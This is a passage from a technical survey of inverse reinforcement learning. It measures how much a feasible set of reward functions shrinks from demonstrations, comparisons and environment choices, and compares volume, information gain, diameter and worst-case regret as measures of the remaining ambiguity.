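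The experimenter then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay there forever, or accept a gamble that sends it forever to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the state's rescaled reward is at most 1 − α, and if it stays, the reward is at least 1 − α. Each experiment halves the possible range for every state at once. With 100 states and an allowed error of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 20 experiments.

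Even this experimenter can't remove differences in scale and added constants, which Amin and Singh set aside as representational. These differences don't affect behaviour, but they do affect volume. In the stay-or-move example with state-only rewards x and y, seeing stay-move leaves the half of the square where x ≥ y. Apart from ties, all the rewards in this half are the same up to scale and a constant, so no further experiment can reduce the volume fraction below 1/2, even though the observer has nothing left to learn. With three or more states, the rewards equivalent to the true one have zero volume, so good experiments can bring the fraction as close to zero as we like.

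Real experimenters have a limited choice of environments, and for them Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that uses the volume directly. For each candidate environment, the experimenter finds the smallest volume that any possible behaviour would eliminate, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. The rule works well because observations have diminishing returns. The more rewards earlier observations have eliminated, the fewer conflicting rewards remain for a new one to eliminate.

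Let OPT be the share of the prior that the best plan with k experiments is guaranteed to eliminate. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule eliminates at least OPT − ε with k ln(1/ε) experiments. Getting within one percentage point of OPT therefore takes at most 4.6 times as many experiments as the best plan.

An observation can't eliminate more volume by coming later, but it can provide more bits. In the table above, seeing move-stay near γ = 1 eliminates 65% of the cube if it comes first, but only 22% if it comes after stay-move at γ = 0. It provides 1.5 bits in the first case and 3 in the second, because in the second it eliminates a larger share of what was left. Once only a millionth of the prior remains, a guarantee to come within one percentage point of the best plan is useless, and a guarantee to come within a millionth needs 13.8 times as many experiments as that plan.

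Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated mazes with 100 cells. One random cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The experimenter could add or remove walls, and it considered 10 random mazes per round. It estimated volumes with 1,000 hit-and-run samples from the feasible set, then used a linear program to pick one reward function from that set. The error was the largest difference between the true and inferred reward of any cell.

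With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and settings tried. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an average error of 0.27, while the better of two ways of picking mazes at random had an average error of 0.97. The greedy rule reached that level after 16 mazes. These results are good evidence that reducing volume also reduces error in the reward, at least when the true reward is sparse and the linear program favours sparse rewards.

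### When two environments are enough

For a noisy agent, two environments can do what would take many for an optimal one. A maximum causal entropy agent with a known temperature leaves only the n numbers in V free in each environment. Suppose the observer sees it under transition probabilities P₁ and P₂ with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Two rewards can both explain everything only if their difference is a shaping term in both environments, so there must be value lists v₁ and v₂ with

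v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, u)v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, u)v₂(s′), for every state s and action u

Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if this forces v₁ or v₂ to be constant. They prove that the behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant. There are nm equations for 2n unknowns, so two environments that differ enough will usually be value-distinguishing.

A condition on all possible value lists is awkward to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action u, they write the matrices I − γ₁P₁ᵤ and I − γ₂P₂ᵤ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than its number of columns.

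If only the discount factor changes, the condition is that for every list of values that isn't constant, some state has two actions that lead to different average values. The stay-or-move environment meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different states.

With the original reward (a = 2 and the rest 0) and a temperature of 1, the agent at γ = 0 stays in state 1 with probability 88.1% and in state 2 with probability 50%. The log-odds of staying are 2 and 0, so a − b = 2 and c = d. At γ = 0.5, the agent stays in state 1 with probability 94.5% and leaves state 2 with probability 70.1%. The log-odds of staying have risen by 0.85 in state 1 and fallen by 0.85 in state 2. This shift is γ times the difference between the states' values, so state 1 is worth 1.70 more than state 2. Substituting this difference into the formula for the reward gives a − c = 2, so the observer knows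 every difference between the four rewards. Observing an optimal agent at two discount factors would still leave a cone with positive volume.

Two environments that barely differ can also pass the test, but small errors in the observed frequencies then cause large errors in the reward. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the test pass when it should fail, since a tiny change to a matrix can raise its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass for the true one to pass too.

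Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. An agent that loves sunshine and one that doesn't care about it behave identically, because neither can affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless unless the agent gains control over the weather.

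They also give a weaker condition for predicting behaviour in a third environment, that observing the agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid with wind, they could never recover the reward, but observing agents under four different wind distributions was enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, but the recovered reward still gave the right behaviour in a third environment. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover it exactly, including the constant, because no combination of these three features is constant.

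All these results assume that the observer knows the form of the noise and the exact action probabilities. Volume is still useful when the agent is optimal, or when the rank test fails and the observer wants to know by how much.

### What a layout can teach

Larian and colleagues study a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it to a machine. They again measure the machine's remaining ambiguity by the volume of consistent feature weights in the unit ball. Their main theorem concerns what the machine can't learn from a single environment, however much feedback the teacher gives there.

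The differences in discounted feature counts between pairs of trajectories possible in environment 1 span a subspace. If a pair in environment 2 has a difference outside this subspace, some weights fit all the feedback from environment 1 but not all the feedback from environment 2. Some direction is then at right angles to every difference in environment 1 but not to every difference in environment 2. Adding any multiple of this direction to the true weights changes no comparison in environment 1, but a large enough multiple reverses one in environment 2. For example, if no route in the training environment touches lava, the learner can't find out how bad lava is.

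Suppose an agent loses a fixed amount of reward for each white cell it crosses and another fixed amount for each grey cell, with no discounting. In one layout it has to cross either one grey cell or three white ones, and it takes the grey. In another it has to cross either one grey cell or two white ones, and it takes the white. It therefore loses between two and three times as much reward on a grey cell as on a white one. The first layout alone leaves half of the disc of possible weights, while both together leave a wedge of 8.1°, or 2.3% of the disc.

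The theorem applies to each layout here because each offers only one comparison, so its differences span only a line, not the plane. But a third layout, with two grey cells against five white ones, would narrow the wedge further even though the first two layouts together already span the plane. The span condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for an environment to leave something unresolved. It can be used to find features or combinations of features that an environment never tests, but not those it tests too coarsely.

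Larian and colleagues illustrate the effect of layout using two small gridworlds with the same two features and true weights. The weights consistent with optimal behaviour in gridworld 1 form a strict subset of those for gridworld 2. A learner taught in gridworld 1 would therefore act well in both, while one taught in gridworld 2 might fail in gridworld 1.

To check that this pair wasn't unusual, they sampled 200 layouts of a 2 × 3 grid, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, with the final cell placed at random. For each layout, they drew the feasible region that remains after all the optimal demonstrations. Some regions were thin wedges. Others were much larger, typically in layouts with more grey cells, where the routes tend to have similar feature counts and a choice between them gives little information about the weights. Many of the regions are wedges narrower than a half-disc.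 A wedge that narrow needs constraints in at least two directions, so the differences in feature counts already span the plane, and the span theorem can't explain why one such wedge is wider than another.

### Demonstrations and other feedback

The teacher can also vary the kind of feedback. Larian and colleagues compare demonstrations with three alternatives:

- a comparison, in which the teacher says which of two trajectories is better
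- a correction, in which the teacher improves on the agent's trajectory from the same starting state
- an emergency stop, which they interpret as a judgement that staying put from that moment would be better than carrying on

With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region. Every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to one or more comparisons, so the set of all comparisons includes all their constraints. To conclude that comparisons leave a strictly smaller volume, Larian and colleagues add the genericity assumption that some comparison would eliminate a positive volume of the weights that the other kind of feedback leaves. This assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, so we can't infer from the theorem how often comparisons have an advantage or how large it is.

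Shaping is one source of such an advantage. The other three kinds of feedback only compare trajectories that begin in the same state, and shaping changes the returns of all such trajectories by the same amount, but a comparison can involve different starting states. Under the original stay-or-move reward, going from state 2 to state 1 and staying there has a return of 2, while moving back and forth from state 1 has a return of 0. Under the shaped version with b = 3, c = −3 and d = −6, the returns are −4 and 0. Asking the teacher which trajectory is better therefore distinguishes the two rewards, which no demonstration in this environment can do.

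Demonstrations do best with a small budget. In one of the gridworlds, Larian and colleagues gave the learner between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible rewards. Comparisons started with a wide region and came close to demonstrations at about 15 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off at larger volumes. Demonstrations had the smallest volume at every budget tested, so the point at which comparisons overtake them, as the paper describes, would have to be beyond 20 queries. Counting queries also favours demonstrations, since one demonstration shows a choice in every state it visits and may take a person much longer to give than a comparison.

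They then let the teacher choose environments as well as feedback. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, lists every distinct constraint that the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until all are covered, and then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. This teacher knows the reward, so it has an easier task than Amin and Singh's experimenter, who doesn't know it and has to plan for the least informative answer.

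The experiments used 50 random 6 × 6 grids and 50 grids with lava, with 10 of each held out for evaluation, and were repeated with 10 random seeds. Regret was the true return lost by acting on the learned reward in the held-out grids. The method had zero regret in the plain grids with every kind of feedback and close to zero in the lava grids. A teacher with the same budget who picked environments and feedback at random had substantially higher regret in the plain grids and some regret in all the lava tests. In the lava grids, this random teacher did better with stops than with comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

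The method counts constraints rather than minimising volume. It removes duplicates, but a constraint that follows from others still counts as much as one that cuts the region in half. Covering all the constraints also isn't always enough to determine the behaviour, because emergency stops constrain the reward too weakly. Across the 50 lava grids, the map for stops shows an average regret of 0.188, with high regret even in some training grids, while the other three kinds of feedback show zero.

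### When the environment is the unknown

Harwood and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the reward, which depends only on the state, and has a uniform prior over the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that seeing an optimal deterministic policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment for any non-constant reward.

With two states and two buttons, this is easy to verify. Suppose state 1 has the higher reward, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of going to state 1 from each state under the agent's policy. The states' values differ by

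V(1) − V(2) = (R(1) − R(2))/(1 − γ(p₁ − p₂))

This is always positive, so in each state the optimal agent presses the button that is more likely to lead to state 1. Under the uniform prior, each button is equally likely to be that one. The policy therefore reveals the answers to two independent yes-or-no questions, which is 2 bits of information.

The general proof uses the same swap as Lazzati and Metelli's argument about unknown transition probabilities. For any two policies π and π′, it swaps the consequences of their chosen actions in every state, so if π was optimal before the swap, π′ is optimal after it. The swap preserves volume because it only reorders the numbers that describe the environment, and repeating it restores the original environment. Both policies are therefore optimal in equal volumes of environments.

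The last step is to show that ties have zero volume. The difference between two policies' returns is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which the returns differ. The mⁿ policies therefore divide the space of environments into equal parts. Harwood and colleagues extend this result to average rewards, to almost all tasks with a fixed number of steps, and to any prior that doesn't change when we relabel the actions.

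The same argument doesn't make the volumes equal when the reward is unknown, because exchanging the rewards of the actions that two policies choose doesn't always exchange which policy is optimal. Stay-move and stay-stay differ only in state 2, so here the exchange swaps c and d. With a = 2 and the rest 0, the swap changes nothing, so stay-move is still optimal and stay-stay still isn't. The agent leaves state 2 because of where leaving takes it, and the swap leaves the destinations unchanged. At γ = 0 destinations don't matter, so the exchange works and each of the four policies has a fraction of 1/4.

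If both the reward and the environment are unknown, we can swap actions' rewards and destinations together. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions to future work, but the argument also works for these rewards if the joint prior doesn't change when we relabel the actions in any state and ties have probability zero. Every policy then has probability 1/mⁿ of being optimal, and observing the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the reward and environment together. This agrees with Lazzati and Metelli, who found that the policies' volumes in the cube are equal when averaged over all environments.

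Some of these bits are about the environment rather than the reward. Suppose each state of the stay-or-move environment has two unlabelled buttons, and the observer doesn't know which of them means "stay". The four possible wirings are equally likely, and the rewards for the buttons come from the cube. The total is always 2 bits, but the split between reward and wiring changes as the agent becomes more patient.

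| γ | Bits about the wiring | Further bits about the reward once the wiring is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.72 |
| near 1 | 0.42 | 1.58 |

The observer learns something about the wiring because patient agents rarely stay put in both states, so the two buttons the agent presses are probably not both "stay". An observer who already knows the environment therefore learns less from a patient agent, because they already knew part of what the policy shows.

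With state-only rewards and a uniform prior over transition probabilities, a policy on its own provides no information about the reward. By the theorem, every policy is equally likely under every non-constant reward, so seeing one can't favour any reward over another. In the example with two states and two buttons, suppose the agent presses left in state 1 and right in state 2. The observer learns that these buttons push towards the same state, which is 1 bit, but not which state. If someone then explains where the buttons lead, the observer gets the other bit and knows which state the agent prefers.

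## Is a smaller volume worth aiming for?

Researchers have tried to reduce this volume as well as measure it, by looking for the demonstrations or questions that shrink the set of possible rewards the most. Later researchers have mostly chosen other goals, partly because volume is hard to estimate and partly because a smaller set of rewards doesn't always lead to better decisions.

### Choosing demonstrations

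*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) studies a teacher who knows the reward and picks demonstrations for a learner that doesn't. The reward is a weighted sum of features and each weight has a limited range, so the possible weights fill a cube. A demonstration rules out all weights under which some other action would have been better. The teacher draws random weights from the cube, counts how many would remain after each possible demonstration, gives the demonstration that leaves the fewest, and repeats.

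This greedy procedure removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same number of demonstrations would remove. As with Amin and Singh's choice of environments, this guarantee holds because adding a demonstration later never removes more volume than adding it earlier.

In one of the test tasks, an agent could reach its goal by a short route over high-penalty ground or a longer route over low-penalty ground. The teacher started its demonstration where the two routes were almost equally good, because the choice there shows most about how the agent trades distance against terrain. Learners that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well as the teacher's learners in two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

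Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to this teacher stopping when the volume falls below a threshold, because what matters is the policy loss, the true return that the learner gives up by acting on the reward it inferred. No threshold on volume guarantees a low loss in every environment. If the threshold is too high, the learner may still choose badly, and if it is lower than the volume of the policy's cone, the teacher never stops.

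The teacher can also stop because it has shown two equally good actions in the same state. The two actions must then have exactly equal value, so the set of possible rewards has no volume. With eight features, the teacher's measure could be zero while seven dimensions of uncertainty remained.

Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, lists the inequalities that define the cone of the teacher's policy, uses linear programming to discard the redundant ones, and adds demonstrations greedily, one at a time, until they cover the rest. It doesn't estimate volume. (Larian and colleagues extended this method to several environments.) The table compares the two approaches on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features.

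| Method | State-action pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |

The volume teacher gave too few demonstrations. Once none of its random weights lies in the remaining cone, its volume estimate is zero and no further demonstration can lower it, even if the cone is still much larger than the cone of the policy. This is a problem with the estimate more than with volume itself. A random walk inside the cone would give a better estimate, but it would take longer and still require the cone to have nonzero volume.

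The set-cover teacher relies on a stronger claim by Brown and Niekum, that any non-constant reward in the policy's cone gives zero policy loss in the same environment. The claim also needs an exception for ties. Suppose an agent in state 1 must move to state 2 or state 3, neither of which it can leave, and its true reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. A reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere isn't constant and also fits the agent's choice of state 2, but it makes a learner indifferent between states 2 and 3, so the learner may choose state 3. Such rewards lie on the faces of the cone, and the claim is correct everywhere else in it. A teacher who cares only about this environment can therefore stop when the learner's cone matches the policy's cone, however large that cone is.

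### Choosing questions

A learner can also shrink the set by asking questions. Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot show a person two trajectories and ask which is better, choosing the pair for which it expects the answer to remove the most volume. If people always pick the trajectory with the higher return, the best question splits the remaining volume in half.

People make mistakes, though, so an answer makes some weights less likely without excluding them. The robot updates its beliefs by multiplying the density of each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would give this answer, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Volume removal measures how much the total falls before the rescaling.

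Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a useless question is always a global optimum of volume removal. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The person picks each copy with probability 1/2 whatever their weights are, so the volume falls by half, which is the most that any question with two options can achieve. Rescaling then restores exactly the beliefs the robot started with. Bıyık and colleagues think the method works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck at some other question before finding this one.

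Information gain, the mutual information between the person's answer and their weights, can be used instead of volume removal. It equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty about it. The difference between the two measures is easy to see for three questions in which each answer is equally likely beforehand.

| How the person answers | Volume removed | Information |
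|---|---|---|
| The options are identical, so at random | 50% | 0 bits |
| Picks the better option 90% of the time | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Always picks the better option | 50% | 1 bit |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these questions, so it may select one about whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, information gain led to faster learning, and people who tried both methods found its questions easier. Information gain also provides a rule for stopping when no question would yield enough information to justify asking it. If answers contain no noise, both methods score an even split between two options highest, so the flaw comes from applying volume removal to noisy answers.

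### From the reward to the regret

The same mistake has appeared in active inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner chooses the state from which the expert gives its next demonstration. Kweon and colleagues (2023) proposed starting where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule in a small grid with a "jail" that the agent can't leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so a noisy expert picks among them at random. The rule therefore selects the jail every time, and the learner never learns anything useful. Two rules based on information gain found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

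One of those two rules selects demonstrations for what they would reveal about the reward, as *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) had already done. The other selects them for what they would reveal about regret, another name for policy loss. It labels each choice of the learner's current policy as correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative, and selects the demonstration that would reveal the most about these labels. If the learner already knows that one action is better than another, this rule does not select demonstrations to find out by how much.

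The two targets gave similar results on 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere. But on 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting states, a version of the regret rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret after about 50 queries, while the reward rule still had some regret left. The unweighted regret rule did no better than the reward rule, so the advantage came from the weighting.

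Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose environments instead of starting states. Their agent is noisy with a known temperature, and its reward is a weighted sum of features. Once the learner has enough data, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around its estimate. Each environment P has an information matrix H_P, which describes how much the agent's behaviour there would change if the weights moved slightly in each direction. The matrices for all the environments observed so far add up to a matrix H, and the ellipsoid is narrow in the directions where H is large. In the experiments, the learner picks the environment with the largest value of

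log det(H + H_P) − log det(H)

For a given confidence level, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/√det(H), so this rule picks the environment that shrinks the volume most. Statisticians call this D-optimal design. The determinants cover only the directions that at least one available environment can reveal, because including any other direction would make them zero.

Reducing volume in this way also limits regret. An ellipsoid with a small volume can still be long in one direction. If that direction affects behaviour in some available environment, observing the agent there would shrink the volume a lot, so the rule soon picks that environment. Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial period of trying every environment in turn, the largest regret in any environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of dimensions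 to be learned, not on the number of environments.

In a test with 100 random mazes, the rule reached the same regret after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The test left out the initial period, which the proof requires but which slowed learning in practice. The rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good.

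The regret in an environment outside the available set has a second part, which comes from the directions that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce that part.

### What one in a million can leave

When the reward has many dimensions, a small volume fraction can still leave a lot of uncertainty about each weight. Suppose the reward has 20 weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the agent's choices reveal only the sign of each weight. Each sign halves the volume, so the fraction left is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. But each weight can still be anywhere in half of its original range.

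We can also ask how well the observer would predict a new choice. Suppose the weights instead have an isotropic Gaussian prior, and the agent chooses between two outcomes whose features differ in a random direction. An observer who knows nothing about the weights predicts the wrong choice half the time. One who knows all 20 signs and predicts using the average of the remaining rewards is still wrong about one time in five. The probability that two rewards favour different outcomes in a random comparison is the angle between them divided by 180°, and the angle between the average reward and the true one is typically about 36°. With 100 weights, knowing every sign would leave only about 10⁻³⁰ of the original volume, but the observer's predictions would be no better.

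The same fraction could also mean that the observer knows one weight to within a millionth of its range and nothing about the other 19. Taking the 20th root of the fraction gives an average width of one half in both cases. This makes fractions comparable between problems with different numbers of weights, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty is spread evenly.

An uneven set can be dangerous. Suppose a 21st feature counts the metres of broken glass the agent crosses, and its true weight is −1. If none of the 20 choices involved glass, the remaining fraction is still one in a million, but half of the remaining rewards give glass a positive weight. A learner that picks one with a weight of +1 would walk over 100 metres of glass in a new building, for a true return of −100, when it could have stood still.

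### Equal volumes with different consequences

A large set of remaining rewards can be harmless. With the cube and γ = 0.9, seeing stay-move leaves 34% of the rewards and seeing stay-stay leaves 2.9%, but in both cases a learner acting in the same environment will act perfectly, apart from ties. Much of what remains is potential shaping, which is harmless in that environment but can't be removed by any number of demonstrations there.

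If the environment changes, the outcome depends on how it changes. Take the cube from 0 to 1 at γ = 0.5, where stay-move, move-stay and move-move each leave exactly 31/108 of the volume, or 28.7%. Suppose someone then blocks one action in one state, so the agent has a choice only in the other state. A learner that starts in that other state must choose using only the rewards that fit the original behaviour. The table shows its average regret if it uses the average of those rewards.

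| Observed policy | Volume left | "Stay" blocked in state 1 | "Stay" blocked in state 2 | "Move" blocked in state 1 | "Move" blocked in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 13.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay-move | 28.7% | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| move-stay | 28.7% | 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| move-move | 28.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The first change blocks "stay" in state 1. An agent in state 2 then either stays there or keeps moving, and staying is better if 3c ≥ b + 2d. This holds for every reward that fits move-stay, because it is one of the two conditions for that policy to be optimal. It also holds for every reward that fits stay-stay, because adding b + c ≤ 2a to twice a + d ≤ 2c gives b + 2d ≤ 3c. It fails for every reward that fits move-move, apart from ties. Stay-move is the only observation that doesn't determine which choice is better, and staying is better for 8/31 of the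 rewards that fit it. So three observations that leave the same volume have different consequences, and which one causes regret depends on which action is blocked.

The observation with the smallest volume never causes any regret here. This favours volume as a measure, although one example with four changes is weak evidence.

### Other measures

Dimension can be used to compare feasible sets that have no volume, such as those of noisy agents with known action probabilities, but it does not measure size. For example, all four policies in the table leave sets of the same dimension.

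Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors list, for each kind of data, every change to the reward that the data can't reveal. Some of these changes are possible only when the reward also depends on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes have the same average as 3 for A and −1 for B, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. The difference matters if the action later always leads to B. The list for one quantity also applies to anything computed from it. A change to the reward that leaves the action values the same also leaves a policy derived from them the same, so if the action values are too ambiguous for some purpose, the policy is too.

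Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, see two drawbacks in this approach. It is often hard to test whether an application tolerates the ambiguity, and the test gives only a yes or no answer. In the table, stay-move fails the test when "stay" is blocked in state 1, and it would fail whether the average regret were 0.056 or a thousand times higher.

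A diameter can take a range of values, but it needs a sensible distance between rewards. The STARC distances that Skalse and Abate use first remove differences such as potential shaping, then rescale each reward to a standard size and measure the distance between the results. For the stay-or-move example, one such distance is the straight-line distance between points on a unit circle, which is at most 2. If we exclude rewards that make the agent indifferent, the diameter at γ = 0.5 is 0.82 for stay-stay, 1.56 for stay-move and move-stay, and 1.60 for move-move. Volume in the ball gives the same order, because a wedge in a plane has only one angle, which determines both measures. In more dimensions, the two can behave differently. Knowing the signs of all the weights leaves rewards up to 90° apart whether there are 20 weights or 100, so the diameter stays at about 1.41 while the volume becomes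 tiny as the number of weights grows.

The most direct measure is the regret in the environment where the learner will act. Lazzati and Metelli define the "uninformativeness" of some feedback for an application as the lowest worst-case loss that the learner can guarantee:

min over decisions x of max over feasible rewards r of L(r, x)

Here L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The decision x can be a policy for a new environment, an estimate of how much better one trajectory is than another, or a reward function.

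The learner that saw stay-move before someone blocked "stay" in state 1 can either settle in state 2 or keep moving back and forth. Settling loses at most 2 compared with moving, when a = b = d = 1 and c = 0. Moving loses at most 1 compared with settling, when a = 1, c = 0.5 and b = d = 0. The learner minimises its worst-case expected loss by randomising at the start, settling with probability 1/3, so that it loses at most 2/3 on average in either case. This worst-case regret is about 12 times the average regret of 0.056. A cautious learner would therefore act differently from one that maximises average reward, even though they have the same feasible set.

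When the decision is a reward, the best choice is the Chebyshev centre, the point whose distance to the farthest feasible reward is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this centre may not be a feasible reward, so the safest choice might not explain the behaviour. With straight-line distance, this can happen only if the feasible set isn't convex, as when the observer doesn't know the discount factor.

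Regret also has drawbacks as a measure. The observer has to know the new environment, and finding the worst case is generally hard because it requires maximising a convex function. The region of rewards also has to be bounded, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge in their paper on reward centroids, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the regret by ten. With rewards between 0 and 10, the worst-case regret above would be 6.7 instead of 0.67, while the volume fraction would still be 28.7%.

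The definition of the loss matters too. Kim and colleagues measure a set of rewards by the largest loss that the true optimal policy would suffer under any of them. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so including one never raises this number. The measure can therefore be zero even when the set contains a constant reward, from which a learner would learn nothing.

### The case for volume

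Volume is most useful when nobody knows yet where the learned reward will be used. It depends only on the prior, the behaviour and the environment in which the observer saw it, so it doesn't have to be recalculated for each new building, as regret does. In Amin and Singh's maze experiments, greedily reducing the volume also reduced the error in the reward. On the 8 × 8 grids, seeking information about the reward worked as well as seeking information about the regret. Both results suggest that general uncertainty about the reward is a reasonable substitute for regret when the agent could end up anywhere.

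In two dimensions, volume gives the exact probability that a new choice will be in doubt. Each new comparison between two outcomes divides the (p, q) plane along a line through the origin. If we draw the plane at its true angles and every direction of the line is equally likely, the probability that the line cuts a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 180°, which is twice its volume fraction in the ball. At γ = 0.5 this probability is 27% for stay-stay, 57% for stay-move and move-stay, and 59% for move-move. In 20 dimensions, volume no longer gives this probability. If the observer knows only the signs of the weights, the remaining set fills about one millionth of the ball, but a random comparison still divides it with a probability of 99.9998%.

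The conversion to bits works in any number of dimensions. Behaviour in a new environment depends on the reward, so the average number of bits an observation provides about the reward is an upper limit on the average number it provides about behaviour in any new environment. With the cube and γ = 0.5, observing the stay-or-move agent provides 1.95 bits about the reward on average. If someone then blocks "stay" in state 1, the agent has two options in state 2, each equally likely to be the best before the observation. The observation provides 0.76 bits about which one is best. The remaining 1.2 bits or so about the reward don't help predict this choice.
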